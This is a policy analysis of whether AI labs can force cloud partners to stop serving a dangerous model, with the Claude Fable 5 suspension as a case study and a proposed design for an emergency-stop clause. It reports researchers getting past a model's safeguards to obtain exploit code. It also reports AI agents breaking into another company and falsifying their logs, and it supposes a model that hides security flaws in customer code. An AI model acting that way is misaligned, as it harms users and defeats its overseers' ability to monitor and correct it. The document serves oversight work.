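SpaceX has the easiest exit, but using it would cost the company a large share of its revenue. Anthropic was its largest customer in the third quarter of 2026 and provided about 34.5% of its revenue, according to Bloomberg figures cited by IBTimes UK. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two customers together now provide more than half of SpaceX's revenue. In the first quarter, before the deal, SpaceX's AI business lost $2.5 billion on revenue of $818 million, an amount Anthropic will pay about every eight days at the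 full rate.

CoreWeave would risk up to about $22.4 billion of contracts if it cut OpenAI off (CoreWeave, 2025), and it could also owe damages. The companies' agreement caps the damages either can claim from the other and generally excludes lost revenue, but neither protection applies to wilful misconduct. If CoreWeave deliberately stopped the service without a right to do so, OpenAI could sue for the income it lost during the outage, with no upper limit.

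Amazon, Google and Microsoft are much bigger than Anthropic, but they would lose in more ways if they stopped supplying it. Anthropic has promised them at least $276 billion, and Sean points out that they are paid only as they deliver the capacity. A cloud company that cut Anthropic off would lose its share of those payments and its fees from selling Claude, and its stake in Anthropic would probably fall in value. Mint reports that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%. At the listing valuation of about $2 trillion, a stake of that size would be worth about $240 billion, so a 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would reduce its value by about $24 billion. Other labs that rent from the same cloud might also move their work elsewhere to avoid being cut off themselves.

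A shortage of computing power reduces some of the provider's losses from stopping a lab's model, because the provider can rent the machines to another customer within weeks or use them to train its own model while a competitor struggles. The lab would also find it hardest to replace the machines during a shortage. The provider therefore has the least financial reason for restraint when a stop would do the most damage.

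SpaceX trains Grok at Colossus II, where Anthropic also rents capacity, so in 2027 it could have to choose between training Grok and supplying Anthropic. For now, it tells investors that it has enough capacity for both.

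## Can a lab stop a model that its partner serves?

A lab can close its own service within moments, but this doesn't stop a partner that holds the weights and has a licence to run them. Microsoft is in that position with OpenAI's models on Azure. Amazon is too with Claude on Bedrock, and Google probably is with the Claude service it manages. To end those services, the lab needs the partner's cooperation or a legal right to demand it. No published document shows that OpenAI or Anthropic has such a right.

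At least one cloud partner has stopped serving a model when the lab asked. In June 2026 Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw Claude Fable 5, then its newest model, and AWS announced the withdrawal the same evening. But the US government had ordered Anthropic to restrict the model, and Amazon had helped raise the alarm about it, so AWS had little reason to refuse.

### What a lab would need

The most direct protection is a right of withdrawal. The lab would name a model and give notice, and the partner would have to stop serving it by a deadline. A right to withdraw a model with six months' notice is useful for retiring old products but not in an emergency.

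A safety exception would limit the licence itself. The partner could run the model unless a defined event occurred, such as a finding that the model helps people make weapons. After that, the partner would no longer have permission to run it. Deciding whether the event has occurred is difficult. If the lab decides alone, the exception gives it nearly the same power as a right of withdrawal, which a partner that has built products on the model has good reason to resist.

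A court can compel a partner that refuses to cooperate, but usually only if the lab already has one of these rights. To get a preliminary injunction in the United States, the lab would have to show that it was likely to win the case and that, without the injunction, it would suffer harm that money couldn't repair. The court would also weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest. Judges can issue a temporary order within a day or so. But if the licence plainly allows the partner to serve the model, the lab will struggle to show that it is likely to win, however dangerous the model is. The contract may also require arbitration.

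The table shows what is public about each partnership.

| Partnership | Right to withdraw a model | Safety exception | Basis for a court order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | None announced | "Appropriate safety guardrails" for models built after AGI (October 2025 announcement); current status unclear | Unpublished licence |
| Amazon–Anthropic (Bedrock) | None public; AWS acted on a request in June 2026 | None public | Unpublished licence |
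| Google–Anthropic (Google-managed service) | None public | None public | Unpublished licence |
| Microsoft–Anthropic | None public; Anthropic runs the model and can stop it directly | None public | Seldom needed, for the same reason |

When OpenAI announced its current terms with Microsoft in April 2026, it mentioned neither a right of withdrawal nor a safety exception. The contract may still contain either or both.

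A lab has more power before it delivers a model, because it can withhold the model until the partner accepts its conditions. Anthropic set such a condition for Fable 5. At the launch, AWS told Bedrock customers that they had to turn on data sharing before they could use the model, because Anthropic requires human review and 30 days' retention of prompts and answers. These customers' data leaves AWS's security boundary, which Bedrock normally keeps closed to model providers. The condition changed how AWS operated the service, but it doesn't give Anthropic the power to end that service.

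According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the US government has also intervened at this earlier stage, asking OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI could comply with much of that request by itself, by not giving the model to anyone else.

### Could Microsoft carry on without OpenAI?

In November 2023, during the crisis over Altman's dismissal, Nadella tried to reassure customers by claiming that Microsoft could continue if OpenAI disappeared, because it had the rights, the people, the compute and the data. If Microsoft can keep running a model without OpenAI, it can probably also keep running one that OpenAI has asked it to stop.

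FTC staff found broader support for part of the claim. They listed cloud companies' access to the intellectual property behind the labs' most advanced models among the key terms of these partnerships, but cautioned that a given term might not apply to all three partnerships.

Nadella's claim covered both serving OpenAI's existing models and continuing its research. Microsoft can probably still serve the models, because it has the machines and its licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032. The licence became non-exclusive in April 2026, which lets OpenAI grant similar rights to others but doesn't reduce what Microsoft may do with its own copies. Even if OpenAI went bankrupt, US bankruptcy law would generally let Microsoft keep using the technology for the rest of the licence, provided it kept paying what it owed.

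The claim about research is weaker now. Transfers of OpenAI's research methods are winding down, so Microsoft might be able to run a model without knowing how to train its successor. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's staff would follow Altman to Microsoft today, and the announced terms don't mention training data. But Microsoft has built up its own research. Its subsidiary GitHub, which makes the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, recommends Microsoft's own MAI-Code-1-Flash as a replacement for an older model (GitHub, 2026).

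Nadella was talking about a case in which OpenAI no longer existed. If OpenAI still existed and objected, it would have more influence over Microsoft. It could publish its evidence that the model was dangerous, which would make Microsoft's customers nervous and expose Microsoft to lawsuits if the model then caused harm. It could also hold back its next model, though that might breach its promise to ship products first on Azure. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and would not want a public fight over safety. For these reasons, Microsoft would probably agree to stop serving a model that was clearly dangerous. The case is harder if the two companies disagree about the danger.

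### Retirement dates

Labs and cloud companies routinely withdraw old models, usually on a published schedule. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists Fable 5's end of life on Bedrock as no sooner than 9 June 2027, a year after launch, following a "legacy period" of at least six months. Google Cloud gives 8 June 2027 as the earliest retirement date. Because the dates are only a day apart, both probably reflect the same commitment by Anthropic.

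However, these are only the earliest possible dates, and the actual dates seem to be later for Claude Opus 4 and the other old models in Google's managed service.

Microsoft also decides when to remove models from its own products, and it doesn't always remove them completely. In June 2026 it dropped GPT-5.2 from most of GitHub Copilot but kept it for code review, according to GitHub's *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex deprecated* (2026). It also scheduled four Claude models for removal on 1 September, but let individual subscribers on annual plans keep one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Such exceptions are harmless in an ordinary retirement, but in an emergency a lab would need to make sure that its request to remove a model from Copilot covered every feature and every group of customers.

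The ordinary process is also far too slow for an emergency, since it would take at least six months on Bedrock. AWS withdrew Fable 5 three days after launch, so it must have a faster process, but the public schedule doesn't describe it.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted customers. Amazon researchers then found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

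Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials on 11 and 12 June. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to the Treasury Secretary. An Amazon spokesperson told Axios only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks.

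Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. David Sacks, a White House adviser, later claimed that Dario Amodei had refused to fix it or take it down. This is one side's account, reported by a secondary source, but it fits Anthropic's public position that the problem was too minor to justify a recall.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent Amodei a letter containing an order that invoked national security, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone.

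We can partly reconstruct how quickly each service stopped. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives the time the letter arrived. Copies of the companies' status notices survive in Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) and in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). IsDown doesn't state its time zone, but its time for AWS's notice matches Pingoru's, which is in UTC. Willison (2026) adds one user's log of requests to Anthropic's API.

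| Eastern time, 12 June | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the letter |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 9:26 pm | AWS announces that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" on Bedrock |
| About 9:59 pm | Anthropic's API answers one user's requests for the last time |
| Time unknown | GitHub suspends Fable 5 throughout Copilot |
| Time unknown | Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry stop offering the model |

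The services seem to have stopped within hours of each other, but not at the same moment, as The State of AI suggests. AWS posted its notice 36 minutes after Anthropic's, though neither notice proves when the models stopped. Anthropic's own API was still answering at least one customer half an hour after AWS's notice, so stopping its own service was not obviously faster than asking its partner to stop. A source told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to IBTimes UK. If the 90 minutes began when the letter arrived, Anthropic missed the deadline by about three hours.

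There is less evidence for the other platforms. GitHub (2026) wrote in a note dated 12 June that it had suspended Fable 5 following Anthropic's announcement. Google Cloud recorded the model's launch in its release notes but not its suspension. Google must have stopped offering it at some point, because Anthropic promised on 30 June to re-enable it on AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry.

AWS had launched the model on both Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS (AWS, 2026). Anthropic could stop the model itself on Claude Platform on AWS, but had to ask AWS to stop it on Bedrock. AWS's wording is consistent with Anthropic having a contractual right to make that request, but doesn't show that it has one.

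AWS removed the models for all users in all regions, although the government had barred only foreign nationals. It may have had the same trouble as Anthropic checking users' nationality, or it may simply have done what Anthropic asked. Either way, it had strong reasons to agree to the removal. Continuing to serve foreign customers could have put AWS in breach of export law, and it could hardly defend a model that Amazon's own researchers had reported. AWS also had a substitute to offer, telling customers they could keep using Claude Opus 4.8. A partner would find it harder to agree if the problem affected every model it bought from the lab.

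The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic restored its own services on 1 July, and the Japanese technology company Classmethod found the model working on Bedrock the same day (*Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026).

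Amazon has no publicly known right to block Anthropic's releases, but its warning helped get a model withdrawn from every platform, including those of Amazon's competitors.

The companies also disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that many less capable ones could identify them. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model, could reproduce the code for exploiting the flaw. Amazon had considered the same findings serious enough to discuss with the government. In another case, the lab could easily be more worried than its partner.

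### An emergency from decision to last copy

Suppose OpenAI discovers that one of its models has been putting hidden security flaws into the software it writes for customers, and decides to stop every copy. The model has been on sale for two months through OpenAI's ChatGPT and API, and through Microsoft's Foundry and Copilot.

The table marks each step as a technical fact (OpenAI can do it alone), a known right (a public contract provides for it) or a request for cooperation.

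| Step | Route | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse new requests | ChatGPT and OpenAI's API | Technical fact |
| End agents' sessions and running instances | ChatGPT and OpenAI's API | Technical fact |
| Have the host suspend servers that OpenAI can't reach | ChatGPT and OpenAI's API | Known right at CoreWeave, under the contract's security standards; request to other hosts |
| Stop delivering copies and updates | Foundry and Copilot | Technical fact, but possibly a breach of contract |
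| Refuse new requests | Foundry | Request to Microsoft |
| Switch to another model | Copilot | Request to Microsoft |
| Shut down instances, including versions that customers have fine-tuned | Foundry and Copilot | Request to Microsoft |
| Delete or lock the stored weights | Foundry and Copilot | Request to Microsoft |
| Confirm that nothing is still running | Foundry and Copilot | Request to Microsoft |

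OpenAI could finish most of the work of stopping the model on its own service that morning. It would close the gateways, end any agents still writing software, disable automatic restarts and stop its own staff from using the model.

Foundry and Copilot would still be running, so OpenAI would call Microsoft and explain what it had found. If Microsoft's engineers reproduced the problem by midday, Microsoft could close the Foundry service and switch Copilot to a different model that afternoon. The Fable 5 suspension suggests that a willing cloud company can act within hours.

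But Microsoft's engineers might test the model and find nothing, because the flaws appear only in certain kinds of code. Or they might find the flaws but consider them no worse than human programmers' mistakes. Hospitals and banks may depend on the model, and removing it without warning could also cause harm. Microsoft could reasonably ask for another week of testing. Its licence runs through 2032, and OpenAI has no publicly known right to override it.

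OpenAI could then stop sending Microsoft updates, but the existing copies would keep working. OpenAI could sue, but its case would depend on licence terms that outsiders haven't seen. It could also warn the public or go to the government, as Amazon did. An export control would suit this problem poorly because it restricts who may use a model, but the flaws would harm American users too. The order against Fable 5 ended all access only because Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from everyone else.

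One possible compromise is that OpenAI could train a filter that catches the hidden flaws and offer it to Microsoft, much as Anthropic responded to Amazon's report with a new classifier. OpenAI could add the filter to its own service immediately, but Microsoft would have to install it in Foundry and Copilot. Until Microsoft did, the two companies would be serving the same model with different safeguards.

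Anthropic could probably stop Claude in Foundry and Copilot without Microsoft's agreement, because it runs the model there, though it might owe Microsoft's customers compensation for the outage. It would have to ask Amazon to stop Claude in Bedrock, and Google to stop it in the service that Google manages.

Suppose OpenAI asks Microsoft to withdraw a model, and Microsoft reports that it has removed it. OpenAI could check that Foundry and Copilot no longer serve the model by sending them test requests. But a copy could still be running in an internal Microsoft tool or as a customer's fine-tuned version under a different name. OpenAI could find those copies only if Microsoft searched its own accounts and shared the results.

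## Should these contracts include an emergency stop?

Labs and cloud companies could agree in advance on what happens when one of them decides that a model is too dangerous to keep running. As far as the public record shows, a lab now has to ask its partner to stop running the model, and a cloud company may have no right to shut it down. An emergency-stop clause would fix that, but it would also give each company a new way to hurt the other. The case for giving the lab the right to stop a model is much stronger than the case for giving it to a cloud company that sells competing models.

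### Where the idea comes from

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how a lab could restrict or withdraw a model after release, since testing may miss a danger or users may later find ways to make the model more capable. The options range from blocking individual users, limiting the number of requests and removing a feature to taking the model off the market and cutting the power. Partners that hold the weights pose a problem, so the paper recommends that labs require them to comply with the lab's decisions. It also recommends that labs and cloud companies share a playbook that sets out what each can see, what each can do, who is liable and when each must inform the other.

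Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that governments could enforce AI rules through cloud companies, much as they use banks to stop money laundering. A cloud company can easily close a customer's account, but they found that it can't single out one model on rented machines without seeing the customer's code or data. That limit applies to the machines Amazon rents to Anthropic, but not to Bedrock, where Amazon can stop a single model.

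*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. None fully explains how several companies should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve or when they may restart. Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. They found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents Perez kept. For AI agents, the missing element was mostly the technical ability to stop them. The classification is rough, but it suggests that a clause should require each company to maintain working stop controls, as well as permit it to use them.

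A lab may also need an emergency stop clause to comply with the law. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic were ordered to withdraw a model, it would need Amazon's help to remove the copy on Bedrock.

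### What the clause would have to specify

The clause has to name the people who may order a stop, because an emergency can happen outside office hours. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a model begins hijacking other users' requests at 1 am. By 5 am the lab's security team understands the problem, but the chief executive is asleep, so the team leader shuts the model down, as a written plan allows. If a partner were also running the model, someone on its night shift would need the authority to accept the order without first consulting the lawyers.

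An emergency stop should require specific evidence. Elon Musk wrote that his company could reclaim the computers it rents to Anthropic if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity", as quoted by Sensemaker, a personal blog. Two companies could argue for months about whether that had happened. A better trigger, suggested by O'Brien and colleagues, is demonstrable evidence that somebody has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The company ordering the stop should also have to show its evidence. When the US government ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5, it disclosed no specific national-security finding, according to Perez. Anthropic responded that such decisions should be "grounded in technical facts".

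The clause also has to list the copies of the model it covers, including customers' fine-tuned versions and the partner's internal tools. Lawfare likened the Fable 5 order, which ended access for everyone, to a sledgehammer. A lab and its partner could instead agree on a partial stop, with a list of hospitals and other critical customers that would keep access or switch to an older model. These exemptions won't always be safe. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, the lab cuts off even its approved customers because attackers could break into their accounts.

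Each step of an emergency stop needs its own deadline. For example, the partner might have 15 minutes to refuse new requests, an hour to shut down running agents and a day to confirm that nothing is still running. The partner should lock the weights rather than delete them, since investigators may need them. OpenAI is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). OpenAI could extend these procedures to its partners by letting its monitoring software close their gateways too, but a false alarm would then take down every service at once.

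Restarting the model should be harder than stopping it. O'Brien and colleagues want outside testers to check the fix, and point to the Covid-19 vaccine trials as a possible example. When a participant fell ill, an independent board investigated and recommended whether the trial should resume. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials. The clause also has to specify what happens if the lab and its partner can't agree on whether to restart. If the stop lapses after a few days, whoever wants the model back only has to wait, but if it continues indefinitely, whoever ordered it can stall.

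Someone then has to review the decision. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging it by what people knew at the time rather than by how it turned out, and publicly naming anyone who overrode a warning. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) favors blameless reviews because staff are more honest when they don't fear punishment. A contract could combine the two by naming the executive who made the decision and protecting the employees who reported the problem.

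The companies should also rehearse an emergency stop together. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop power that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". Current preparations seem to focus on each lab's own systems. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Anthropic's safety policy promised to develop procedures for restricting access in an emergency, but did not mention sharing information with outside parties during an incident.

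### Three ways to assign the decision

The contract could let either company order a stop alone, require both to agree, or leave the decision to an independent body. Suppose each company independently has an 80% chance of recognizing a real emergency within an hour and a 10% chance of mistaking a harmless incident for one. If either can act alone, they would order a stop in 96% of real emergencies (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) and 19% of harmless incidents (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If both must agree, those figures fall to 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and 1% (0.1 × 0.1).

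| Who decides | Real emergencies stopped within an hour | Harmless incidents stopped | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either company alone | 96% | 19% | A company uses the stop as commercial leverage |
| Both companies together | 64% | 1% | One company stalls or doesn't answer |
| Independent body of equal skill, with the same evidence | 80% | 10% | The body hears too late or is afraid to act |

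These numbers hold only if the companies make their mistakes independently. In practice they would share evidence and often make the same mistake, so the designs would differ less. The calculation also doesn't account for bad faith.

Toyota lets any worker on its production line pull a cord to stop it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that labs consider sharing authority in a similar way. The cord works well partly because a short pause in a factory causes fairly little disruption. Wrongly stopping a widely used model could interrupt work at thousands of companies, so a right for either party to stop it alone needs stronger safeguards.

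Requiring both companies to agree to a stop is a poor arrangement for an emergency, because either one could block the stop to keep selling the model. Microsoft and OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board also made decisions jointly, but it reviewed models before release. Joint consent would be more useful for restarts, where delay is usually safer.

An independent body has less commercial reason than the lab or its investor to stop a model or keep it running. One example is the panel that was to verify AGI for Microsoft and OpenAI, an outside body whose decision would trigger contract terms. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose placing a supervisor inside each lab with the power to halt certain actions, including the release of very capable models. All participating labs would pay into a fund for the supervisors, and no lab could dismiss its own supervisor. They argue that this arrangement could begin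 with a contract rather than a law.

Such a contract would bind the lab but not necessarily its cloud partners. If the supervisor halted Claude, Amazon would have to stop running it on Bedrock only if Amazon's agreement with Anthropic required it. The supervisor might also be slow, because under the proposal a concern goes to a senior manager, then to the lab's board and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. Even a supervisor with enough power may hesitate to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

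### The case against giving a competitor the switch

If Google could stop Claude on suspicion alone, some customers would switch to Google's own model, Gemini, and might not come back when the suspicion proved wrong. Heim and colleagues expected their proposals to have little effect on competition, because the proposals would cover only the largest cloud companies and customers. But Heim and colleagues were mainly discussing rules set by governments, whereas a private stop clause would let a competitor decide whether the lab had done something dangerous.

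The best protection is a narrow trigger, limited to events that an outsider can verify, such as an agent attacking computers outside the lab's account. Checking whether an event qualifies might take minutes or hours. The companies would again have to negotiate over dangers that nobody thought to list. For instance, the trigger would not apply if OpenAI's model were hiding security flaws in customers' software.

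Cloud companies might also use the clause in a commercial dispute. Microsoft reportedly considered suing OpenAI over its deal with Amazon, and a company in that position might be tempted to invent a safety problem. A short time limit would reduce the temptation. The cloud company could stop the model immediately, before any review, but the stop would end after 72 hours unless an outside reviewer extended it.

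A three-day emergency stop may be too short for a reviewer to understand the problem. The restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a reviewer might have to extend a stop several times on incomplete evidence. Even three days could cost a lab substantial revenue. At its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in about $380 million in 72 hours, although a stop by one supplier would put only part of that at risk.

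The threat of damages would discourage honest alarms as well as false ones, so the contract should protect a company that acts in good faith and discloses its evidence. O'Brien and colleagues suggest exempting emergency stops from promises about uptime. They also suggest that labs could pool some of their losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs.

Labs could abuse the clause as well. OpenAI, for example, might withdraw a model from Azure to push customers toward its own API. To prevent this, the contract could require a lab to stop its own copies whenever it orders a partner to stop. This wouldn't delay an emergency stop, but it would make a false alarm expensive for the lab. The rule would need an exception for faults found only in the partner's version, such as a missing safety filter.

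The cloud company also usually knows less about the model than its developer does. Heim and colleagues cite research in which software identified types of AI work from hardware data with 95% accuracy, but they warn that a 5% error rate may be too high in practice. Recognizing the type of work doesn't reveal whether the model is dangerous. The companies' disagreement over Fable 5 shows that a lab and its investor can judge the same evidence very differently.

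An outsider may notice a problem before the developer understands it. In May 2026, OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorized traffic from AI agents they were testing but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. When the agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face that month, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez. The agents had also falsified their activity logs, so another company's records could be more reliable than the lab's.

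The contract could let the cloud company act on the evidence it can see, after giving the lab a short time to explain. Half an hour would be enough for many incidents, but some unfold faster. In 2012, faulty trading software cost Knight Capital $440 million in less than an hour. The companies could save time by choosing outside experts in advance and clearing them to see confidential evidence.

The lab and the cloud company should probably have different rights. The lab should be able to order every partner to stop at once, provided it stops its own copies too. The cloud company should be able to stop the lab's service only if it observes an event listed in the contract and the lab doesn't respond in time. That stop should last only a few days unless an outside reviewer approves a longer one. Restarting should require both companies' consent, and the reviewer should decide if they disagree.

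Cloud companies have reason to resist even an emergency stop clause. Microsoft gave up its exclusivity partly to secure its access to OpenAI's models, and a stop clause would make that access less certain. A lab could still make the clause a condition of delivering its next model, as Anthropic did with data sharing for Fable 5.
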